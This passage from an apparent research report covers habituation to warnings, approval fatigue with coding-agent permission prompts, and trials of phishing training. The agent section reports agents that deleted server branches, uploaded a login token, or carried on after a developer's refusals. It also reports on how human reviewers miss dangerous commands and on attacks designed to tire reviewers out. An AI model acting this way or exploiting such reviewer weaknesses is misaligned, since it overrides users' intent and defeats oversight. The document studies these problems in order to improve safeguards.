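People may be habituated to a warning they have never seen. Phones and computers show many messages that have nothing to do with security, and designers deliberately give them a consistent look. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested whether habituation to such messages spreads to security warnings. They hired 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into animated and photographic ones. After each picture, a notification showed the person's score, and they had to click to continue. For half of the participants, a different message replaced the notification after the first picture. The other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed 14 notifications.

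Two of the security messages looked much like the notification. One asked for the user's location, and about 25% of people accepted it when it came first, compared with about 46% of those who had already dismissed the 14 notifications. The other asked to install a browser extension, and acceptance rose from about 25% to 39%, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Two other messages, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, looked quite different from the notification, and people were no more likely to accept them after the notifications. As a check for tiredness, some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead. They responded to it no faster when it came fifteenth than when it came first.

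However, the messages differed in what they asked as well as in how they looked. Saving an unknown program may seem more dangerous than sharing a location, whatever the window looks like, and only about 3% of people agreed to save the program in either position. A cleaner test would show the same request in two designs.

### Repeated prompts about AI output

These findings should carry over to any message about AI output that appears often and always looks the same. Habituation doesn't depend on whether a person or a model produced the content the message refers to. The small print under a chatbot's answers is extremely repetitive, and the scans suggest that attention to it starts to fall the second time it appears. Varying its design would slow the decline but not stop it.

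A coding agent's permission requests can arrive far more often than the five warnings a day in the app store, so the programmer's attention has less time to recover. A request to do something irreversible, such as deleting a folder, should look different from the ones the programmer approves all day. Making the programmer type the folder's name would probably keep them reading it, but this is too slow and annoying for routine requests.

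The evidence is less clear on whether people habituate to the answers themselves. The law student gets different paragraphs each time, with no warning attached, and reading them is the task rather than an interruption to it. According to the theory, new text should keep attracting attention. But students using the app store became worse at acting on lists of permissions even though the lists changed with every app, which is some reason to doubt this. A chatbot's even tone and tidy layout might have the same effect as a familiar frame, but experiments on warnings can't show whether they do.

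If the student does check less over time, the cause could also be trust rather than habituation. Fifty good answers in a row are a sensible reason to read the next one less critically, and a new layout wouldn't change that. An experiment could separate the two by giving people a long series of answers, some of them wrong, and changing the layout or imposing a day's break partway through. If people then caught more errors, habituation would be the more likely cause. The wrong answers should come from a model trained on approval rather than be planted at random.

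Restoring attention may also achieve less with AI answers than it did with warnings. Students in the app store knew which four requests to refuse, and the fake publisher's name had zeros in it, so anyone who read the text and knew what to look for could spot the problem. A wrong time limit in an AI answer looks just like a right one, so even after retyping it letter by letter, the law student would have to look up the statute to check it.

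## Approval prompts in a coding agent

A coding agent works in a loop. The developer types a task, such as fixing a bug, and a language model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A program on the developer's computer carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share them. The logs contain about nine actions for every message a person typed. More than 45% of the actions were shell commands, which are text instructions that control a computer directly.

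A shell command can do almost anything the developer could do at the keyboard, including deleting a folder or uploading a password. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of its agents' mistakes. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code from a server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster. Both went further than their users wanted in order to finish a task, without any attacker involved. An attacker can also cause harm through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

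Permission prompts give the developer a chance to stop such actions. In early 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. These prompts are interruptive, like full-page browser warnings, because the agent waits for an answer. But a browser warning appears only after a certificate fails a check, while a permission prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, so the developer can't judge how risky a command is from the fact that a prompt appeared.

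### What the approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which users who have seen many requests approve new ones out of habit, without reading them closely.

The approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of all requests, which is more than real users do. Most real refusals are presumably about something other than danger, such as a command that is pointless or slow. The rise from 93% to 97% means that refusals fell by more than half, but either less careful users or better models could have caused that.

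People's settings are stronger evidence. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

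Some people switch approval prompts off just to be rid of them, though doing so can be sensible, for example on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read the prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of those users knowingly accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

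### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

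Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check, which Anthropic was testing as a replacement for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this pattern, which appeared much faster than in the three-week app-store study. But testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain some of the difference.

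Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, however, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have picked up the habit of approving from other work with agents, or from years of dismissing dialogs. They may also have had little reason to care, since the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if the test environment were ruined. In the bank study by Schechter and colleagues, people using their own accounts were about 1.7 times as likely to turn back at the full-page warning as those playing an invented customer. If real stakes made the same proportional difference here, the testers would still have caught only about 24% of the commands.

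The testers' discriminability is also uncertain, because Anthropic did not report how often they refused harmless commands. If they did so 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, their d′ was about 0.8, well below the 1.9 of the judge in the first section's example. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results cannot show whether a few testers read every prompt or all of them read prompts occasionally. If a few read every prompt, a company could find such people and give them the riskiest approvals.

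Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these numbers. They appeared in the announcement that the automated check would replace most permission prompts by default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. Poor results from human reviewers made that change look safer. The announcement calls the planted commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

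Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, was convinced that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he noted that the check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic was more guarded in March, when it wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems, and that someone who already approved every action carefully might be worse off with it. The August announcement still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people review commands when they are busy with something else. The 13.6% is little evidence of how well a specialist would review a single change to a payment system with full attention.

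Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Unlike the testers, these users had real projects to lose. But they chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

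### Studies from outside the company

Independent researchers have mostly asked developers about their habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool.

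People probably overestimate their care in such surveys. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. The groups differ, though, and a developer may read requests carefully at work but not in a paid test.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions, with 61% often approving at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest.

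Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of one. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. These percentages don't count mistakes, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

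Human approval looks much better in an experiment from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions it proposed, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and about 6% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

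Several differences could explain why these people did so much better than Anthropic's testers, though the experiment can't show which ones mattered. They saw 18 prompts rather than dozens. Seven of the 18 were bad, while the testers had one bad prompt in a whole session, and bad items are harder to catch when they are rare. The prompts described each action in plain language, including who would receive a message or how much something would cost. Supervising the assistant was also their whole task, so they weren't trying to get a program working as well.

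Some of the 40% that got through may not have been mistakes. The assistant's call to the airport to confirm a flight went beyond the task, but 30 of the 34 people approved it, perhaps because it seemed helpful. Only 12 let it read their private messages.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who were asked about every action, though they felt just as much in control.

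### Plans and single commands

Before starting a large task, Claude Code can present a plan for the developer to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual approval requests. This suggests that people still supervise their agents but have given up on checking every command.

In the Claude Code sessions studied by Baumann and colleagues, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their messages. The figure is approximate because a language model did the classification. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often.

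A plan is easier to judge than a command because it comes up less often, it is written in ordinary language, and the developer knows what the finished program should do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews the designs now in use and finds that most prompts show only the raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any code.

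But the 39% may have little to do with danger. Someone can reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or because they have thought of a better idea, and rejecting it at that stage takes almost no effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People who reject plans for the first two reasons are certainly reading them, but they may be looking for problems other than danger.

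A plan can also look fine even when one of the commands used to carry it out is harmful. In an example Anthropic adapted from its log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete the copies on the server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. Most developers would have approved a plan that said "remove old branches".

Checking at a few points along the way is a compromise between approving one plan and approving every command. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming intermediate steps cut task time by about 14% compared with confirming only at the end, and that 81% of participants preferred it. This shows that a few well-placed checks needn't slow people down, but not that they catch more dangerous actions. The obvious next experiment is to repeat Anthropic's test with a harmful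 step hidden in a plan.

### From browser warnings to permission prompts

The main lesson of the browser research, to interrupt people less often, applies even more strongly to coding agents, because an agent that asks before every command shows far more unnecessary prompts than Chrome showed warnings. Developers also still seem to pay attention to the prompts that matter. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But deciding which requests are harmless is harder than checking a computer's clock, because the same command can be safe in one folder and disastrous in another. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in mid-2026 and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that they could not see into and had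 little control over.

Better wording may help more in approval prompts than it did in browser warnings. Chrome's new wording barely changed what people did, but they already knew from the old warning that something was wrong. A raw command often doesn't show what it will affect, so a prompt that listed the files the command would delete would give the developer new information. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of code have changed, were less likely to wave through four of the seven kinds of action, including destructive commands. This hints that seeing the effects of an action helps, but these developers may simply be more careful.

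Someone who turns back from a faulty website has avoided it, but a coding agent whose request is refused may look for another way to finish the task. After one developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on. The developer couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

Unlike optimized output, the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and nobody had trained a model to make them look safe. Commands that looked safe would presumably get past more people, but only 5% of reviewers caught the obvious ones, so the catch rate can't fall much further. Disguise would most affect careful readers, who would have refused the planted command but might approve one that looked safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed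 to tire reviewers out or to show them harmless-looking summaries.

Commands could also come to look safer even without an attacker. Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past approvals which requests to let through. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If developers also trained the agent itself on those approvals, they would be selecting for whatever tired people approve. Users approve 97% of requests, and the training data would label all of these as good, including the dangerous ones users hadn't read.

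## Trials of phishing training in workplaces

Training is an obvious remedy if people approve dangerous requests without reading them. Employers have used it against phishing for nearly twenty years. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether it works by running trials with more than 50,000 employees.

Large employers commonly use two kinds of training. The first is a yearly set of videos about online threats, followed by a quiz. The second is called embedded training because the lesson comes during ordinary work. Between the yearly sessions, the security team sends employees simulated phishing emails, and those who click the link see a page explaining that the email was a test and what they should have noticed.

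### Learning from a mistake

Ponnurangam Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed embedded training because people rarely looked for security advice. The method draws on research showing that people learn by doing and that feedback helps most right after a mistake. A simulated phishing email provides both, since the employee makes a real decision and sees the lesson within seconds. *Protecting People from Phishing* (Kumaraguru, Rhee and colleagues, 2007) reports laboratory experiments in which embedded training worked better than the security notices companies usually sent out.

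*Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru, Sheng and colleagues, 2008) reported that the laboratory findings held up in a trial at a Portuguese company. Slides from 2009 by Carnegie Mellon's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory were a little more cautious. According to the slides, people could learn from web training material "if only we could get them to read them!" Those who had read it spotted more phishing sites but also raised more false alarms, so some of the gain may have been suspicion rather than skill.

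Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), in *Going Spear Phishing*, objected that many participants in early studies were students imagining what they would do if a message reached their inbox. The Portuguese trial avoided that problem but had no true control group that got the same emails without training. Without one, researchers can't tell whether employees learned something or the later emails were easier to spot. Caputo and colleagues ran their own trial with a randomly chosen control group and found no significant difference between the trained and control groups after three rounds of emails.

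### Five groups at a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial so far. UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023.

The medical centre randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, employees who clicked on a phishing email got either a page of tips or an interactive exercise with questions, and the lesson was either general or adapted to that email. Those who clicked in the fifth group saw only an error message. The emails used ten lures, or pretexts for getting people to click, and members of each group received them in one of four orders.

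People in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than people in the control group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of lure affected click rates far more than training did. The table shows how many recipients clicked on each lure, and how much lower the average click rate was in the four training groups than in the control group.

| Subject of the email | Recipients who clicked | Reduction with training (points) |
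|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.8% | −0.3 |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| Enrolment for benefits | 7.6% | 2.2 |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% | 2.8 |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.2% | 0.8 |
| Document to sign | 9.6% | 1.1 |
| Building evacuation plan | 10.3% | 3.0 |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% | 2.1 |
| Dress code | 27.7% | 2.9 |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% | 0.3 |

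Switching from the password email to the vacation email would raise an attacker's click rate by 29 percentage points, many times more than training lowered it. Click rates also differed widely between lures on similar themes. Four times as many people clicked on the email about vacation as on the one about benefits.

A lesson probably lowered the click rate of those who saw one by more than the 1.7 points. Embedded training reaches only people who click, so most members of the training groups had not yet had a lesson when a typical email arrived. As a rough estimate, if about 30% had had one and only they benefited, their click rate would have fallen by five or six points. This larger effect doesn't help the employer much, because the other 70% could still click on the next email.

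Annual training had no detectable effect. Every employee had to take it, so Ho and colleagues compared people by how long ago they had finished. Those who had completed the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for a repeat. The comparison rules out a strong benefit that fades over the year, but it could not detect a lasting benefit because everyone had taken the course.

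### Most people click eventually

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked on a phishing email. After eight months, 56% had clicked on at least one, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth.

One might suspect that a careless minority does most of the clicking. A simple calculation can test this. Suppose that everyone was equally likely to click on a given lure and that earlier clicks made no difference. For the eight most widely sent lures, the chance of avoiding all of them is then

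0.98 × 0.92 × 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.81 × 0.69 ≈ 0.34

so about 66% of people would click at least once. The same assumption also predicts how many would click repeatedly.

| Emails clicked on | Actual share of employees | Predicted share if all were equally likely to click |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 56% | 66% |
| At least 2 | 26% | 25% |
| At least 3 | 9.8% | 5.5% |
| At least 4 | 3.5% | 0.7% |

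(Some employees received fewer than eight emails, so the predictions are slightly too high.)

At least one click came from 56% of the staff, not far below the prediction, so clicks were only modestly concentrated. If a fixed fifth of the staff had done all the clicking, that figure could not have passed 20%. The group of repeat clickers was about five times as large as chance would produce, but it accounted for only around 15% of all clicks. An employer who stopped all of these people from clicking would still get about 85% of the clicks.

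With embedded training, companies train only the employees who fail a phishing test, but passing one test is weak evidence that someone doesn't need training.

### Lessons that nobody reads

More than half of the training sessions at UC San Diego Health ended within ten seconds. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% registered no time at all, although software that blocks page scripts may account for some of these. People clicked the button to mark the lesson as complete in only 24% of sessions. This rate was about the same for first lessons as for later ones, so fatigue with the training doesn't explain it. In an earlier laboratory study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on their training, which may be one reason laboratory results look so much better.

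Interactive lessons seemed to help people who finished them. Their odds of clicking on a later phishing email were 19% lower than those of people who were given an interactive lesson but didn't finish one. But finishing was voluntary, so the people who answered every question may simply have been more conscientious. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished the plain page of tips did no better than those who closed it. However, finishing that page only meant reaching a button at the bottom, which takes less commitment than working through an exercise, so different kinds of people may have finished the two lessons. Only a trial that randomly required some people to finish could show whether the interactive lessons themselves reduced clicking.

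Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, came closer to that. They studied 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, and those assigned training had to complete it before the test. One group watched videos and took a quiz, a second also practised on sample emails, and a control group of 462 had no training until the study was over. Each person then received one simulated phishing email.

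| | No training | Videos and quiz | Videos, quiz and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 9.8% | 10.6% | 10.4% |
| Reported the email | 8.9% | 9.5% | 9.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The email itself again mattered more. Rozema and Davis rated each email on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is based on the number of visible signs of fraud and how well the message fits the recipient's work. 7.0% of people clicked on emails rated easy to detect, compared with 15.0% for those rated hard.

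The control group had only 462 people because the company had to train most of its staff to comply with regulations. The margin of error on the difference in click rates is therefore nearly three points either way, so the trial is good evidence against a large effect but could have missed a benefit as small as the 1.7 points at UC San Diego Health. The early results on reporting were misleading. In an interim poster covering about 4,000 employees, Rozema and Davis (2025) announced that interactive training raised reporting by 37%, but in the full sample the gain over the control group was one percentage point.

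### A trial in which training backfired

An earlier trial had a much larger control group and a worse result. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent each eight simulated phishing emails. If employees in the training half did something dangerous, such as entering a password, they saw a page with an explanation, a video and optional quizzes. The other half saw no training page.

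The half with training clicked 3,593 times, and the half without it clicked 3,087 times. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, at 2,730 against 2,155. About the same number of people in each half made no mistake or only one, but 801 people with training clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 without. This is what one would expect if the lesson caused the difference, since nobody saw it before their first mistake.

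One possible reason comes from a questionnaire. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that a security system had caught a real attack. This explanation is plausible but not established, because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire.

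A similar page slightly reduced clicks in San Diego, which is puzzling. The companies, emails and lessons all differed, and either result could be specific to its workplace. Both trials make a large benefit unlikely.

### Warnings and shared reports

Lain and colleagues also tested two measures that worked much better than the lesson. One was a warning at the top of the email. They randomly split the employees into thirds. One group got no warnings, another got a short warning that the email looked suspicious, and the last got a longer one that listed the reasons, such as a link whose real address differed from the one shown.

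Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, those with the short warning 1,427 times and those with the long one 1,289 times. The short warning, a single sentence, cut clicks by almost two-thirds, and the list of reasons in the long one added no significant benefit. As with Chrome's redesigned certificate warning, people didn't need the explanation to act on the warning.

These warnings were always right, because the company put them on every simulated phishing email and never on a genuine one. Real filters can't confidently classify many emails, including harmless ones. Employees who kept seeing the warning above ordinary invoices would probably begin to ignore it, as people did with certificate warnings. The trial measured how far people follow a reliable warning, and the company still needs software that can produce one.

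The other measure was a button for reporting suspicious emails. Employees reported only about 9% of the simulated phishing emails, but a phishing campaign usually sends the same email to many people. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees receive it, between 8 and 25 will report it. About a tenth of reports arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour, so the security team would probably get its first report early enough to remove the email from most inboxes.

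Employees kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the 15 months. Over the last five months, their reports would have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails. They also reported thousands of harmless messages, but a second automatic filter dealt with most of these, and security staff had to check only about one or two emails a day. A false alarm does little harm in this system, because the employee who raises it doesn't have to decide alone whether the email is genuine.

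Reporting a phishing email doesn't protect whoever opens it first. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated phishing emails that received both clicks and reports. For about half of them, the first report came before the first click.

### A reminder instead of a lesson

Failing a simulated phishing test might make people more careful for a while, even if they don't read the lesson that follows. In a second trial, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of the lesson's content from that of the reminder. They sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over six weeks in 2021. Employees who made a mistake either saw a training page at once, got an email the next morning linking to it, or got an email with no lesson but a warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training. The control group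 was never told of their mistakes.

The table includes only people who entered their login details on at least one of the fake sites, and gives the share who did so on two or on all three.

| After a mistake | Two sites | All three sites |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson at once | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next morning | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Warning of compulsory training | 14.0% | 1.5% |

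All three measures reduced repeated mistakes, and the warning with no lesson did at least as well as the lesson. The ranking of the three measures is uncertain because the 7.9% in the control group was only ten people and the 0.7% was one. The warning email also did more than remind employees, since it contained a threat and went to their managers too. Still, the content of the lesson seems to have added little.

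Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, support this finding. Most of those who had seen the training page hadn't read it. One said, "I closed it as soon as I knew it was a phishing email test". The few who had read it said they already knew the advice. They could describe the usual signs of phishing but weren't thinking about phishing while they worked through a full inbox, so more knowledge would have helped them little.

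Employees who took the compulsory training after a second mistake did no better afterwards than similar employees who didn't take it, although few people reached that stage. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email didn't increase reports either.

The benefit of a reminder probably wears off. That might explain why a training page helped in this trial, where the emails came a few weeks apart, but not in the earlier one, where they were spread over 15 months. An employer could send reminders more often, but people get used to repeated messages, and these trials didn't test how many reminders employees could get before they stopped noticing them.

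### The evidence for training

Many studies report that training works, and Baki and Verma list several. In one, a game improved people's ability to spot phishing sites, while reading material on the same subject didn't. In another, a university programme showed an effect after 63 days but not after ten. Most of these studies are small. The game had 40 players, and a successful study of embedded training had 36 participants. According to Lain and colleagues, the large meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, are inconclusive about whether gains in knowledge change behaviour. Baki and Verma also found poor reporting in user studies, which makes their results harder to combine.

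Companies that sell training report much larger gains. In its *2025 Phishing By Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025), KnowBe4 puts the average share of employees likely to fall for phishing at 33.1% before training, and promises a reduction of up to 86% within a year. Click rates can easily fall over time if the later test emails are less convincing. If UC San Diego Health had sent everyone the vacation email in January and the login email in December, clicks would have fallen by 94% even if nobody had learned anything.

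*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) is a more careful study that supports training. During 2024, more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies owned by one European group each received up to ten simulated phishing emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The emails' success rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months.

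That is a large drop, and compulsory lessons at least avoid the problem of people closing pages unread. Tóth and colleagues also found that, during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about a quarter of the people who fell for the emails. Experience evidently helps, though it could be experience with the company's normal emails rather than with the tests.

But the companies had no untrained control group, and their 31 emails each fooled between 0% and 36% of recipients. Some of the fall may have happened because later emails were less convincing.

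Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who made one mistake didn't make another, and credit the training. That figure would be high even without training. Overall, 5.1% of the emails fooled their recipients. If each of ten emails had a 5.1% chance of fooling each person, and nobody learned anything, about 78% of those who made a mistake would have made only one.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 employees of an American university who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Of those who clicked on one email and saw the training lesson, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't clicked. Much of this gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this statistically, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and seeing the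 lesson made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click next time.

The design of the lesson seemed to matter. The increase nearly disappeared when the page explained which feeling or mental shortcut the email had exploited and urged people to report such emails. Marking up the suspicious parts of the email, as many training pages do, seemed to make matters slightly worse. These results are promising but not conclusive. The university used each lesson with only one email, so it is hard to tell whether a lesson was good or its email was easy to learn from. Since everyone who clicked saw a lesson, it is also unclear whether the lesson caused later clicks or just failed to prevent them.

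| Trial | Employees | Untrained control group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | 14,733 | Half of the employees | More clicks with training |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | 4,554 | 510 | Fewer repeated mistakes, but a warning did as well as a lesson |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | About 3,950 | 1.7 points fewer clicks |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 462 | No detectable effect |
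| Tóth and colleagues | Over 1,300 | None | Success rate of emails halved |
| Hydari and colleagues | 19,341 | None among those who clicked | More clicks after a lesson, depending on its design |

The controlled trials are consistent with training having a small benefit, or a short-lived one among people who have just made a mistake, but they make it unlikely that training alone halves the number of clicks. No controlled trial has yet tested compulsory lessons after every mistake over a full year, and such a trial would be worth running.

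### Training people to judge AI outputs

The phishing trials suggest that a yearly course on the failings of chatbots would do little to keep made-up citations out of a law firm's work. Employees who fell for phishing often knew the warning signs but were too busy to look for them. A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases can also be too busy to check the citations.

Feedback, however, could be better than in phishing tests. The firm could mix answers it already knows to be good or faulty into the ones that staff review, and tell each person straight away which faults they missed and which good answers they wrongly rejected. A phishing test gives no feedback to someone who deletes a genuine email about vacation policy, so it can teach people to distrust everything. A lawyer who learned about both kinds of mistake would have a better chance of improving discriminability (d′) rather than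 just becoming more suspicious. Simulated attacks could give users of coding agents similar practice.

The planted errors would have to be the kind that people overlook. A good source would be answers that earlier reviewers accepted but a specialist later found to be wrong, though these are expensive to collect. The firm would also need to keep the errors equally hard to spot, or it could mistake a run of easy ones for progress, as an employer can when it sends easy phishing emails.

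Without planted answers, people may get no feedback. For example, a law student may never learn that a time limit in an essay was wrong.

Employees can learn to look at the sender's address, which takes seconds, and many still don't do it. Someone learning to check AI answers would have to recognize when an answer is worth checking and then spend several minutes on it. Busy people are unlikely to do that more readily.

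Training may work better for professional reviewers. Judging AI outputs is their job, so the training wouldn't interrupt some other task, and they resemble the laboratory volunteers who took their lessons seriously and improved. A trial could test this by giving trained and untrained reviewers the same outputs and counting the errors they miss and the good answers they reject.

Shared reporting worked well against phishing, but it would be harder to use against chatbot errors. An employee who reports a phishing email can protect a hundred others who received the same one. A chatbot writes a new answer for each student, so reporting one answer doesn't remove the mistake from the next. A developer could still use the reports to find recurring errors. Reporting also requires that somebody notice what the others miss. If training a chatbot on people's approval has left mainly the errors that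 nearly everyone overlooks, a hundred readers may not report any of them.

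## Why rare and well-tailored phishing emails get through

The most successful test emails at UC San Diego Health were about everyday topics such as vacation policy, and each probably arrived among hundreds of genuine messages. Such emails are hard to catch because they are rare and fit the reader's working life. Rarity mainly makes people less willing to call an email phishing, which is a change in response bias. A good fit makes phishing look more like real mail, which lowers discriminability (d′).

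### Attacks at 1%, 5% and 20%

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people handle 300 emails in a simulated office job that involved sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer, so each halving of their share lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

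The experiment was small. *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security company Kaspersky, reports 33 participants, all of them students. One percent of 300 emails is three attacks per student, so if a third of the students were in each group, the result for 1% rests on about 33 attacks in total.

Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, varied the share of phishing emails and the number of emails people had to sort, and concluded that both can influence how people classify emails. But participants' accuracy was close to chance in every experiment, so it had little room to fall. Participants were also overconfident and didn't find the task hard. Sawyer et al., in *Cyber Vigilance*, found that people monitoring a system for cyberattacks performed worse when attacks were rarer and when events came faster.

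Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox", because a better automatic filter makes people worse at catching whatever it lets through. The filter is still worth having. Suppose 100 phishing emails reach a company and the staff catch 60, so 40 get through. If a filter removes 95 and the staff catch only one of the other five, four get through. But the company can no longer count on its staff to catch 60% of the phishing emails that reach them.

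### The best threshold

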